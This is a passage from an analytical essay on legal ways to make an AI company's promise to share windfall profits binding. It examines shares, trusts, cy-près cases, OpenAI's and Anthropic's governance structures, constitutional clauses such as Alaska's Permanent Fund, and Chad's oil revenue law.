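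The shares could also go into escrow, where a third party holds them and releases them to the fund when an agreed condition is met. The company can then commit a large stake in advance, but the fund receives it only if a windfall comes. If the condition is that profits pass 1% of world output, the company can fight over its accounts just as it could under the Windfall Clause. A fixed date would leave much less to argue over. Trustees could hold the shares instead, under duties that a court would enforce.

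Owning a tenth of the shares doesn't automatically give the fund a tenth of the profits, however. The board decides whether to pay dividends, and fast-growing companies often pay none. If our company earned $1 trillion and paid out a fifth, the fund would receive $20 billion rather than $100 billion. The money the company kept should make the shares more valuable, but the fund could spend that gain only by selling some of them.

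The company can also strip a shareholding of its value without taking back any shares. The easiest way is dilution, which means issuing new shares to other people. A fund that owns 5 million of a company's 100 million shares has 5%. If the company issues another 100 million to others, the fund has 2.5%. The fund's loss depends on the price of the new shares. Suppose the company is worth $100 billion, or $1,000 a share, and the fund's stake is worth $5 billion. If investors pay $1,000 for each new share, the company gains $100 billion in cash and the stake is still worth $5 billion, but the fund will receive a smaller part of later profits. If insiders pay $1 a share, the stake falls to about $2.5 billion and the insiders gain the difference. A top-up clause would prevent both kinds of loss by giving the fund one free share for every 19 that the company issues to anyone else.

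Directors could also hurt the fund by selling the promising division to another company on terms that favor the buyer, or by paying themselves most of the profits as salaries. If the fund's shares carry no votes, it can only complain to a court afterward. Ordinary votes wouldn't help much, since 5% rarely decides anything. A small holder needs the right to veto particular acts, such as selling the main technology or changing the rights attached to its shares.

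### OpenAI's offer and the Sanders bill

OpenAI has suggested a voluntary transfer of shares. Its April 2026 industrial policy paper called for a Public Wealth Fund to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. According to WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman had been discussing a government stake with the Trump administration since 2025. In July the *Financial Times* reported talk of a 5% stake. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same share of its equity. The equity would go into a fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays the state's residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. The government would pay nothing for the shares, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington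 a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American.

The offer is still only a proposal. WinBuzzer reported in June that the two sides had settled no terms and signed no term sheet, and no agreement was publicly known by early December. So the terms that would decide what the 5% is worth in ten years are all still open: whether the shares would carry votes, whether the fund would receive more when OpenAI issued more, and who could sell them. Dilution would be a real risk, because OpenAI made its pitch ahead of a planned stock market listing, and companies that list usually issue new shares.

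The timing also suggests how such a gift could turn into a bargain. Tom's Hardware notes that news of the offer came days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. Axios points out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a vested interest in such decisions.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take ten times as much, and by law. On June 18, 2026, he introduced S. 4825, a bill to create a public fund. At valuations from that time, the fund would hold about $7 trillion, and a yearly payout of 5% would give everyone in America a little over $1,000, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI proposes handing over up to 5% stake to US government* reports that Sanders and Altman discussed the idea of a public fund directly.

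The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would block many of the ways a company could weaken the government's shareholding. Any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI models, data centers, computing hardware or advanced robotics would have to issue enough new shares to give the government half of the total. It would have to do this in every class of share, so founders couldn't keep the votes in a separate class. For every share it later issued to anyone else, including employees, it would owe the fund another one. A company that handed over too few shares would owe 60% instead of 50%.

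Moving the business would be harder too. Companies with both AI and other operations would have to split them within 90 days, and the separated AI company could not lend to outside businesses or form joint ventures with them. The tax would also cover most innocent buyers, because anyone who bought a large enough AI division would become liable for it, whereas a contract binds only the company that signed it. A company that moved abroad would still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States. But the rule exempts companies with substantial business in their new home country, and it would not cover a sale to new owners who ran the company from abroad.

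The protections in Sanders' bill against Congress and the president are much weaker. A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint the members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But the commission could not send anyone a check. The bill authorizes Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, less running costs, but Congress would have to pass a law each time to release the money and decide how to use it. No payout could require the fund to sell shares, but the bill does not otherwise forbid selling them. Congress could also repeal the bill as easily as any ordinary law.

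A later government might well want to sell the shares. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) recount in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that the Trump administration has already turned a grant to the chipmaker Intel into a 10% stake and made shareholding deals with more than two dozen other companies. They favor public shareholding but complain that the public has had little say in these deals, and they mention critics who already want the government to privatize its stakes. A future Congress could sell the AI fund for the same reasons and use the proceeds for tax cuts.

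None of this is close to becoming law. In June, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Sanders plans to reintroduce a different bill in January, which would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026). Unless the wealth fund bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. If Congress did pass it, President Trump could veto it.

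Both plans would also pay only Americans. Our AI company made its promise to everyone on Earth, and about 96% of them would receive nothing from either fund. O'Keefe and colleagues regard the ability to send money across borders as one of the Windfall Clause's main advantages over a tax.

### Who controls the shares

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks schemes for sharing AI wealth by how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces it, meaning the companies and machines. Philanthropy gives them none. Under a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, citizens have control only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate companies. A sovereign wealth fund also makes the state a shareholder on their behalf, so it can collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives each person shares of their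 own. At the top of the ranking, Trammell and Ho imagine owners who can physically switch off some of the machines.

More control doesn't always mean more safety, because each scheme is open to attack from a different side:

| Scheme, from least to most control | What citizens hold | An easy way to take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing they can enforce | Donors stop giving |
| Universal basic income | A payment set by law | Legislators cut it |
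| Sovereign wealth fund | Shares in the state's name | Legislators sell them or redirect the money |
| Universal basic capital | Shares in their own names | The company dilutes them |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares and a means of stopping machines | Someone disables the switches |

The Windfall Clause is philanthropy backed by a contract. The Sanders bill would create a sovereign wealth fund, as would the version of OpenAI's proposal modeled on Alaska's fund. Axios reports that OpenAI's shares might instead go into Trump accounts, the investment accounts the government has set up for children. That would be closer to universal basic capital. A new government could redirect a fund's dividends with one budget vote, but it could take shares out of millions of private accounts only by openly expropriating their owners.

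Trammell and Ho observe that a fund that uses its votes aggressively may in some ways give citizens more control over the company than individual shareholdings do. A commission with half the votes could block a sale of the company's main technology. Millions of people with $125 of shares each would probably not read the notice of the meeting, and if their shares carried no votes, they couldn't block the sale even if they did.

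Trammell and Ho also give a reason to think all this control may be unnecessary. Every developed country makes large payments to people whose work the market doesn't value much, above all the elderly, and those payments have lasted. This is evidence that a plain promise of income can hold. But the elderly vote in large numbers, and the workers who pay for their pensions expect to grow old themselves. The owners of a fully automated economy would not expect to need a basic income one day.

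If the promised cash payments did continue, people who wanted more security could use the money to buy shares. Trammell and Ho reply that many would save too little or invest badly, and that widely spread ownership might protect people other than the owners. The worry about saving also applies to shares the government hands out, because someone short of money may sell them in the first week. The government could restrict sales, as some plans for universal basic capital propose. Owners would then keep their shares for as long as legislators left the restriction in place, but someone who badly needed $125 this year would have to wait for the dividends.

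## Irrevocable trusts and the courts' power to change them

A company could put the promised shares in an irrevocable trust if it doubted that legislators would protect them or that eight billion recipients would hold on to them. The company would transfer the shares to trustees, who would hold them for stated beneficiaries, and would keep no right to take them back.

### How a charitable trust works

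A trust separates legal ownership of property from the right to benefit from it. If a trust holds shares, the trustees' names go on the share register, and they collect the dividends, cast the votes and decide when to sell. But they must use the trust's assets only for the people or purposes named in the trust deed. They must also follow the deed's other terms, invest with care, keep accounts and put the trust's interests before their own. A trustee who takes money from the fund must repay it, and if a trustee goes bankrupt, his creditors can't take the trust's assets.

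New management at our AI company could not cancel such a gift. To undo it, management would have to persuade the trustees to break their duties or a court to change the terms.

A private trust for everyone on Earth would probably fail in England. In *McPhail v Doulton* (1970), Lord Wilberforce suggested that even a trust for all the residents of Greater London might be too wide to work. A new private trust in England can also last at most 125 years, because the law limits how long owners can tie up property for private people. A charitable trust avoids both problems. It needs a purpose rather than a list of people, and it may last forever because its purpose must benefit the public.

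However, the company would have to change its promise for the trust to qualify as charitable. Relieving poverty and improving health are charitable purposes, but paying everyone an equal sum, including the rich, probably isn't. Under a charitable trust, people would receive whatever the trustees chose to fund, and nobody could claim an individual payment of $12.

Most of them also could not sue. The attorney general usually enforces a charitable trust on the public's behalf, and England also has a regulator, the Charity Commission. Other trustees and some people with a special interest in the trust can sue too. This partly solves the problem that no one would hire a lawyer over $12, since one official can sue for everybody. But enforcement then depends heavily on that official, whose government may want the company's taxes or need its systems.

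### When a court may change the purpose

Permanent trusts can outlive their usefulness, so courts can redirect the property to a similar purpose under a power called cy-près, from Norman French for "as near as possible". England's *Charities Act 2011* sets out the procedure.

First, the trust must fit one of the situations listed in the Act. The trustees may have achieved the original purpose, or be unable to carry it out. The purpose may need only part of the money. The fund may be more useful if combined with another that has similar aims, or the area or group of people it was meant for may no longer be suitable. Someone else may already be meeting the need adequately, or the purpose may no longer be charitable, or no longer be a suitable and effective way to use the property. In many of these situations, the decision-maker must weigh the spirit of the gift against present social and economic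 conditions.

Once there is a case for changing a trust's purposes, the trustees have a duty to seek the change. The court or the Charity Commission can then make a scheme with new purposes. It must consider the spirit of the original gift, how close the new purposes are to the old ones, and whether they would be suitable and effective today.

AI could bring about several of these situations at once. Suppose our company's trust exists to treat malaria and its income rises to $100 billion a year. Treating malaria might take only part of that money, or a cheap new vaccine might end the disease. Redirecting the rest to other illnesses would then keep to the spirit of the gift. But a government could use the same flexible wording to redirect the money to its own priorities.

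In the United States, the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted in some form, lets a court act when a charitable purpose becomes unlawful, impracticable, impossible or wasteful. Under the Maine Legislature's *Cy pres*, the trust then doesn't fail and the property doesn't go back to the giver, but the court may redirect it in a way that fits the giver's charitable purposes. The West Virginia Legislature's *Cy pres* requires the court to follow the giver's intention as nearly as possible, and has a trustee or someone with a special interest start the case.

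A company could weaken all this with a clause that sends the shares to someone other than a charity if the purpose fails. The Utah Legislature's *Cy pres* lets such clauses override the court's power. If our company named itself as the recipient, it would gain if its own trust failed.

### The Buck Trust and the Barnes Foundation

Beryl Buck, a widow from Marin County, California, died in 1975. She left the rest of her estate, mostly shares in an oil company, for the needy and other charitable purposes in the county. The estate valued the shares at about $11.7 million for tax purposes, but Shell bought them in 1979 for $253 million. The San Francisco Foundation's *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust* reports that the foundation, which distributed the money, ended up giving far more to Marin, the Bay Area's wealthiest county, than to all the others combined.

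In January 1984 the foundation asked a court to let it spend some of the income in four neighboring counties. It argued only that the money could do more good elsewhere, not that Marin had run out of needs. The trial began in February 1986 and lasted nearly six months. To prove this, the foundation had to call its own staff to explain how its grants in Marin had been inefficient, which enraged the charities that had received them. It gave up in July and resigned as trustee. Other parties continued to pursue the request, but the judge refused it on August 15. The trust paid more than $12 million in lawyers' fees.

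The case changed no law because nobody appealed, Dale (1987) points out in *The Buck Trust*, though many people remember it as a landmark on cy-près. Under that doctrine, California courts could then redirect a gift if its purpose was illegal, impossible or impracticable, and almost all legal observers thought "impracticable" too narrow to cover a gift that was merely inefficient. The Uniform Trust Code adds "wasteful" to those grounds, which might give a similar request a better chance today.

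The foundation's own rules also let it change a donor's purposes without going to court, if its distribution committee agreed unanimously. The committee voted four to two for a change, with one abstention, so the change failed. Buck's lawyer, John Cook, testified that he would not have recommended the foundation if he had known of this power. Anyone setting up a trust for AI profits would need to check the trustees' own rules as well as the deed.

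In 2002 the Barnes Foundation's trustees, who were short of money, asked a court to let them move its art collection from suburban Merion to downtown Philadelphia. Albert Barnes, who died in 1951, had left strict instructions for the collection. Three Philadelphia foundations had promised to help raise $150 million if it moved, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004). Super Lawyers' *Keeping Matisse in the Hood* describes how the judge, Stanley Ott, made the board study alternatives, including selling art that was not on display, and would allow a move only if it was the least drastic departure from Barnes's wishes. He approved the move in December 2004. Quimbee's *The Barnes Foundation, a Corporation* explains that he relied on a related doctrine called deviation, which lets a court change how trustees run a trust without changing its purpose.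 He also let the board grow from five seats to 15.

A court that has loosened the terms once may loosen them again. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What you need to know about changes to the Barnes Foundation* (2023) reports that in July 2023 the same court allowed the foundation to lend paintings to other institutions.

The Barnes case suggests how a rich outsider could change a trust without breaking any law. The donors offered to rescue the foundation if it moved, and the judge had to weigh the move against bankruptcy. An AI company might cause a trust's shortage of money as well as offer the rescue. If the trust owned only the company's shares, the directors could stop paying dividends or dilute the shares, wait until the trustees ran short of cash, and then offer money in return for new terms. The trustees could guard against this by selling some shares early and buying other assets, though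 the trust would then receive less of any later windfall.

People who object to a change may never get a hearing. The art critic complained in Broad Street Review that Ott refused to hear from students, neighbors and Montgomery County because they lacked standing, the right to bring a case, even though the county had a plan to keep the collection solvent in Merion. The attorney general's support, however, helped persuade Ott to allow the move, according to Art Law Report (2011). In the Buck case, the attorney general opposed the change and the judge refused it. Two cases are too few to show that judges follow attorneys general, but an AI company that wanted to escape a trust would probably seek the attorney general's support first.

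### When the state wants the money

In both American cases, the government accepted that a court should decide. English founders of chantries had no such protection. A chantry was an endowment that paid priests to sing masses for the founder's soul, often forever, and many also supported a school or gave alms. In 1545 Parliament let Henry VIII take chantry property, citing misuse of the endowments and the cost of his wars with France and Scotland. Some families had expected this and taken their endowments back, but the Act gave the king those too. He died before seizing most of the chantries. Under a second Act in 1547, Edward VI's government took more than 2,000, on the ground that masses for the dead were superstitious. It refounded some of the schools and sold much of the land, largely to pay for war.

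Parliament changed the law, so no trustee had to break his duty and no judge had to act dishonestly. American charities have somewhat more protection. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court stopped New Hampshire from taking over a private college by rewriting its charter. That protection works only if the state obeys a court enforcing a constitution that overrides the state's own laws.

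For a long time, the Islamic waqf protected property from rulers more effectively. An owner dedicated land or shops permanently to a purpose, such as a mosque, a school or a public fountain, and a caretaker managed them under a judge's supervision. The economist Timur Kuran argues that the waqf was partly a bargain between rulers and the rich. Because the property was sacred, a ruler who seized it would look impious and lose support. Officials who feared confiscation could shelter their wealth in a waqf and pay themselves to manage it, while the public received services the ruler would otherwise have had to provide. Rulers sometimes took waqf land anyway. The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II seized a great deal of it in the fifteenth century, but his son gave much of it back.

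The waqf was a commitment device whose penalty came from religious opinion rather than a court, and it failed when that penalty shrank. From 1826 the Ottoman government brought major waqfs under a ministry and diverted much of their income. Egypt abolished family waqfs in 1952. Kuran thinks the system's rigidity made this easier. Caretakers often couldn't change a founder's instructions or pool small funds to meet new needs, so reformers could present the takeover as modernization. Cy-près might have removed some of that grievance, which is one reason to prefer an adjustable trust even when the aim is to make it last. (Whether anyone should bind later generations at all is a separate matter.)

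An AI trust that paid for clinics in 150 countries might win the kind of popular loyalty that protected waqfs. But a government that had taken over the AI company and no longer needed popular support would lose little by angering the clinics' patients.

### How long a trust might last

Let *h* be the chance that a trust fails in any one year, because someone seizes it or its managers abandon its purpose. If that chance stays the same, the probability that the trust lasts *t* years is

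(1 − *h*)ᵗ.

Small differences in *h* add up:

| Yearly risk of failure | Chance of lasting 50 years | 100 years | 200 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.07% | 97% | 93% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 36% | 13% | 2% |
| 4% | 13% | 2% | 0.03% |

Published estimates cover most of that range because they measure different things. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton tracked investment returns in 23 major countries from 1900 to 2018. Two of those countries, Russia and China, expropriated investors nationwide, which works out at about 0.07% a year. That figure leaves out trustees who lose interest in the purpose and seizures from particular groups. The economist Philip Trammell looked briefly at institutions founded over the past thousand years or so with the aim of lasting, and very tentatively estimated 0.5% a year for seizure and drift from the original purpose combined. About 4% of American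 nonprofits close each year, though many of them depend on constant fundraising and have no endowment.

The *Investing to give report* (2020) by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, is more optimistic. It compares giving now with investing for ten years and then giving, and finds that the risk of losing the money or the original values matters less than investment returns or the chance to learn what works. A fund could reduce that risk by being legally separate from Founders Pledge and bound by law to spend on charity. The report's conclusion is plausible over ten years, since even a 2% yearly risk leaves the fund an 82% chance of surviving. But those two safeguards protect a fund from its managers and sponsor, and neither was the threat to the chantries.

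The report's own example, Benjamin Franklin's bequest, was a success. Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be invested for up to 200 years, and by 1990 Boston's fund held $5 million and Philadelphia's held $2.3 million. But we can't learn much from these two funds about how such bequests usually do, because people rarely write about the ones that disappeared.

Counting failures can mislead too. *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, a forum post, quotes a reply that many waqfs failed together, in the same conquests. A waqf with a 0.5% yearly risk of conquest has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. Dividing it into a billion small waqfs in the same region wouldn't produce millions of survivors, because one conqueror could take them all. If that happened, the billion failures would be evidence of one disaster and wouldn't show that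 each waqf was fragile.

AI makes a constant yearly risk especially doubtful. Suppose a trust faces a risk of only 0.1% in 99 years of a century, but a shift in power during the remaining year gives it a 50% chance of failing. Its chance of lasting the century is then

0.999⁹⁹ × 0.5 ≈ 45%.

Someone who studied only the quiet years would have predicted 90%. Most of the historical estimates come from periods when no one had overwhelming power, so they are better guides to ordinary changes of management and government than to the shifts that AI might cause.

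### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to benefit humanity. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns and promised everything above the caps to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. This commitment to share benefits was much like the Windfall Clause, in that it would be worth little unless OpenAI became enormously profitable.

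OpenAI renegotiated this promise before it fell due. In October 2025 its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The new company has ordinary shares with no profit caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, then worth around $130 billion, or about $16 for each person on Earth. It also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The foundation said it would start by spending $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks, but it set no deadline.

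The foundation is an incorporated charity, not strictly a trust, but its assets are also committed to charitable purposes. Its quarter of the company is worth far more than the old promise if OpenAI does moderately well. Under the old terms, though, the nonprofit would probably have received most of the extreme profits the caps were designed for. Its claim on such profits is now much smaller.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had the power to challenge its restructuring. In May 2025, after talks with them, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company. Under the final terms, the nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors, who must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. The foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release. The two boards had almost the same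 members, so the foundation agreed that within a year at least two of its directors would not sit on the company's board. Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of major governance changes.

These are real concessions, and no beneficiary could have won them alone. But California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also announced that OpenAI had committed to stay in the state. He was bargaining to protect the interests of everyone on Earth with a company that his own state wanted to keep as an employer and taxpayer.

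Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, tried to enforce its original purpose himself. California's attorney general refused to let him sue in the state's name, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). OpenAI (2025) then argued that Musk had no standing and that there was no charitable trust to enforce. The second argument was hard to dismiss, as Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor quoted by Fortune (2025), said that a donor without a binding contract can't stop a nonprofit from becoming a for-profit company.

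Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the case go to trial. She found that Musk didn't lose standing by giving $38 million through an intermediary, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. He sought as much as $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm, Fortune (2026) reported. On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

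A claim of breach of charitable trust had to be filed within three years. The Daily Journal explains that Musk said the breach was complete, or that he learned of it, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, while OpenAI pointed out that it had set up the for-profit arm in 2019. The jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken a trust, or whether one existed. Musk promised to appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

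A company that meant its promise could avoid much of this argument by declaring a trust in a signed deed and naming people who may sue. It could also require the trustees to publish any change of terms, so that the time limit doesn't expire while outsiders are still working out what happened.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly in 2023, holds a special class of shares that lets its trustees choose some of the company's directors, rising in stages to a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and are supposed to balance the public's interests with those of shareholders. The trust doesn't hold any set part of the profits for anyone. Its trustees could protect a promise to share benefits by choosing directors who would keep it, but Anthropic would have to make that promise separately.

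A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement, which is normally required. The required majority grows as the trustees gain power over the board. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard for an experimental design, and the history of the waqf supports some caution about rules that no one can correct. But shareholders might gain a great deal from changing the trust, especially if directors chosen by the trustees were about to give away part of a windfall, whereas an attorney general or a judge gains nothing personally from changing a charity's terms.

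Similar people have the power to enforce the trust. Under the design Anthropic described, the company can enforce it, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The public, whose interests the trustees are meant to consider, has no right to enforce it.

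## Constitutional clauses that guarantee a share of wealth

Parliament could take the chantries because no English law ranked above an Act of Parliament. In most countries today the constitution outranks ordinary laws, so a government could try to bind its successors by writing a promise to share AI wealth into the constitution. Lawyers call this entrenchment, which means making a legal rule harder to change than ordinary law.

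### How hard a clause can be to change

The mildest form of entrenchment requires a larger majority than usual. Amending Germany's Basic Law, for example, takes two-thirds of the votes in both chambers of parliament. In Alaska, two-thirds of each legislative chamber must propose an amendment, and a majority of voters must then approve it. The state senate has only 20 members, so seven can block any amendment.

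Some constitutions forbid certain amendments altogether. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law rules out any amendment that affects the principles of human dignity, democracy and the social state, or the division of the country into federal states. The Federal Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment that breaks this rule. Article 79(3) doesn't list itself among the things it protects, but most German lawyers think it does so implicitly, which would prevent legislators from repealing the ban and then changing what it covered. Anyone drafting a similar clause for AI wealth could make this protection explicit. Under Article 146, however, the whole Basic Law lapses if the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

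Germany comes closest to an unamendable right to a share of wealth. In 2010 its Constitutional Court derived a right to a minimum standard of living from human dignity and the social state, two principles that the constitution protects from amendment. Politicians therefore can't abolish the right. The court ordered parliament to recalculate welfare benefits but left it wide discretion over the amount.

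A constitution can protect a fund without giving anyone a right to be paid from it. Suppose the home country of our AI company collects a tenth of the company's profits in tax and wants the money to reach its residents. If a clause only requires the state to put the money in a fund and never spend the capital, later politicians could legally spend all the income on roads or tax cuts. A clause that entitles each resident to an equal payment every year, with no further vote by the legislature, would let residents sue if they weren't paid.

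### Alaska's fund and its dividend

In 1976, shortly before oil began to flow through the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, Alaskans voted to amend their constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state must put at least 25% of its mineral royalties, lease rentals and similar revenue into the fund, and may use the principal only for investments that produce income. That income goes into the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law".

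The legislature created the dividend by ordinary statute in 1980, and the amendment doesn't mention it. The US Supreme Court struck down the first version because it paid longer-standing residents more. The first checks, for $1,000 each, went out in 1982. The statute takes 21% of the fund's net income over five years and sets aside half of that for dividends, which equals 52.5% of an average year's income. If the fund earned $4 billion a year, 700,000 residents would share $2.1 billion, or about $3,000 each.

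For more than 30 years the legislature approved the amount the formula produced. In 2016, after a fall in oil prices had caused a large budget deficit, it set aside an estimated $1.362 billion. Governor Bill Walker used his line-item veto to cut this to $695.65 million. Each resident received $1,022, about half what they had expected.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. Alaska's constitution forbids dedicating revenue to a special purpose in advance, "except as provided in" the section that created the fund. That section sends the fund's income to the general fund unless the legislature provides otherwise by law. The three argued that the dividend statute was such a law, so the money should move automatically each year and the governor could not veto it.

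The Alaska Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. As Justice Winfree explained in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the section dedicates only the mineral revenue that goes into the fund. The phrase about income lets the state keep that income in a different account until the legislature decides how to use it, but doesn't let the legislature commit it permanently. The court also looked for evidence that anyone in 1976 had intended more. A committee report from that year mentioned dividends only as one possible use of the income, and the aim was to give later legislatures "maximum flexibility". Neither the ballot nor the governor's newspaper column told voters that the income could be dedicated. Alaska's founders had banned dedicated revenue so that every program would have to compete for money each year, and the court concluded that this requirement also applies to the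 dividend.

The fund's principal is therefore much better protected than the dividend. To spend the principal, politicians would need the votes of 41 of Alaska's 60 legislators and then a majority of voters. A governor can halve the dividend by veto with the support of only 16 legislators, because an override takes three-quarters of the legislature.

Alaska's legislature has set the Permanent Fund dividend in budget negotiations since 2017, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). Governor Mike Dunleavy had proposed about $3,900 for 2025, but the payment was $1,000, the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The 2026 payment was $1,200, including $200 for energy costs, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's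 *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

Legislators had a budgetary reason to pay less. Figures in Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) imply that Dunleavy's dividend would have cost about $2.7 billion, more than the state was spending on its education and health departments combined. The $83 billion fund also pays for more than half of state operations. The newspaper notes that legislators have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020, which suggests that pressure from voters now partly protects a dividend that the constitution doesn't guarantee.

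Alaskans could guarantee the dividend by amending the state constitution. Dunleavy proposed such amendments, but the legislature never put one to the voters. A legislature that also pays for schools out of the income that funds the dividend has little reason to give up control of it. A country would find it easier to guarantee payments from AI wealth before its budget depends on the money.

### Mexico's right to a share of profits

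Article 123 of Mexico's constitution has entitled individual workers to a share of their employers' profits since 1917. For decades the right was worth little, because the constitution left the amount to local commissions, most of which never set one. A 1962 amendment gave the task to a national commission of workers, employers and officials. In 1963 the commission set the share at 20% of profits after generous deductions for the employer. It changed the share to 8% of taxable profit in 1974 and to 10% in 1985, where it has stayed.

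Workers who don't receive their share of the profits can claim it, and a union may lawfully strike over it. Many employers got around these protections by moving their staff into a separate company that supplied labor to the main business and made hardly any profit, so the workers' 10% share was very small. In 2021 Mexico banned most such arrangements, but the same reform capped each worker's share at three months' wages or the average of the worker's last three payments, whichever was higher.

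For an AI company, that limit would matter far more than the percentage. Suppose the company makes $1 trillion in profit with 1,000 employees, each paid $200,000 a year. A tenth of the profits would be $100 billion, or $100 million per employee. Three months' wages would be $50,000 each, or $50 million in all, so the company could comply with the constitution by paying workers 0.005% of its profits. Employees who had received larger payments before the limit applied could get more for a few years.

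Even without the limit, the money would go to 1,000 people. In 1917 industry depended on a large part of the population, so a right for workers covered much of it, but a company run mostly by AI would have few workers to pay. To last through that change, a clause would have to name residents or citizens as the beneficiaries and set their percentage in the constitution itself.

### Chad's oil money

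Chad's promise to spend its oil money on the poor failed even though it set fixed percentages. The promise was an ordinary law, but its foreign backers gave it protections that few constitutional clauses have.

In the 1990s Chad was one of the world's poorest countries and had oil it couldn't export without a pipeline through Cameroon. A group of companies led by ExxonMobil would build one only if an international development bank took part. This gave the World Bank, which lends to poorer countries, a strong hand. According to World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009), Chad passed a law in 1999 that divided its royalties and dividends from the oil in advance. Out of every $100 million in royalties:

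- $10 million went into a Future Generations Fund, for use after the oil ran out;
- $4.5 million went to the region that produced the oil;
- $72 million went to priorities such as health, education and roads;
- $13.5 million went to the general budget.

The companies paid the money into an escrow account in London, where Chad's government couldn't freely withdraw it. A committee that included members of civil society had to approve priority spending. The account also ensured that Chad repaid its loans.

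An early warning came in 2000, when the government spent much of a $25 million bonus from the oil companies on military equipment. The agreement didn't cover the bonus, so this broke no rule. Oil revenue began arriving in late 2003, earlier than expected, and rising prices soon made it much larger. The government's annual revenue grew from about $112 million in 2000 to more than $2 billion in 2008, when almost 90% of it came from oil.

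During 2005 Chad's government asked the World Bank to agree to changes in the law, and the Bank refused. On December 29 the National Assembly changed it anyway. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *The Chadian experiment*, the amendments abolished the Future Generations Fund, moved its $36 million into the general budget and added security to the list of priorities. On January 6, 2006, the Bank suspended $124 million that it had not yet paid out for eight projects. It also froze the government's withdrawals from the London account. President Idriss Déby still signed the amendments into law.

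The freeze was potentially the stronger penalty because it cut the government off from its own oil money, but it worked only while the oil companies kept paying into the account. Their wells were in Chad, so the government could put pressure on them. International Crisis Group reports that the government responded by threatening the companies. According to the World Bank's evaluators, the companies stopped paying into the account for a time at the government's request, with the lenders' permission. There were also unconfirmed reports that the government threatened to nationalize the oilfields.

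In July 2006 the Bank settled. It accepted the end of the Future Generations Fund, and Chad promised to spend 70% of its whole budget on the priority sectors, which no longer included security. In 2007 Chad spent about 58%, mainly because military spending rose sharply. In August 2008 the Bank asked Chad to repay its remaining loans early. Within weeks Chad repaid the full $65.7 million, as much as the government took in every 12 days at that year's rate, which ended the arrangement.

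The World Bank had the most power over Chad before the pipeline existed. Afterward it could withhold aid and call in loans, but neither penalty grew with the price of oil. Chad never became powerful by world standards, but it only had to become strong enough to resist one lender. This suggests that a party may need little strength to escape a promise when the penalties are fixed in advance.

The government blames its security problems. Rebels did attack the capital in 2006 and 2008, and International Crisis Group credits the diverted oil money with defeating the rebellion in 2009. But the World Bank's evaluators mostly blame the government's lack of commitment. They also criticize the detailed percentages as too rigid for such an unstable country, but doubt that any other design would have worked without that commitment. They judge that the priority sectors probably received more while the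 promise lasted than they would have without it.

President Déby could probably have amended Chad's oil law even if it had been in the constitution. The constitution limited how many terms a president could serve, and Déby had repeatedly said he would respect the limit, but in 2005 he removed it through a referendum that the opposition boycotted.

### How long constitutions last

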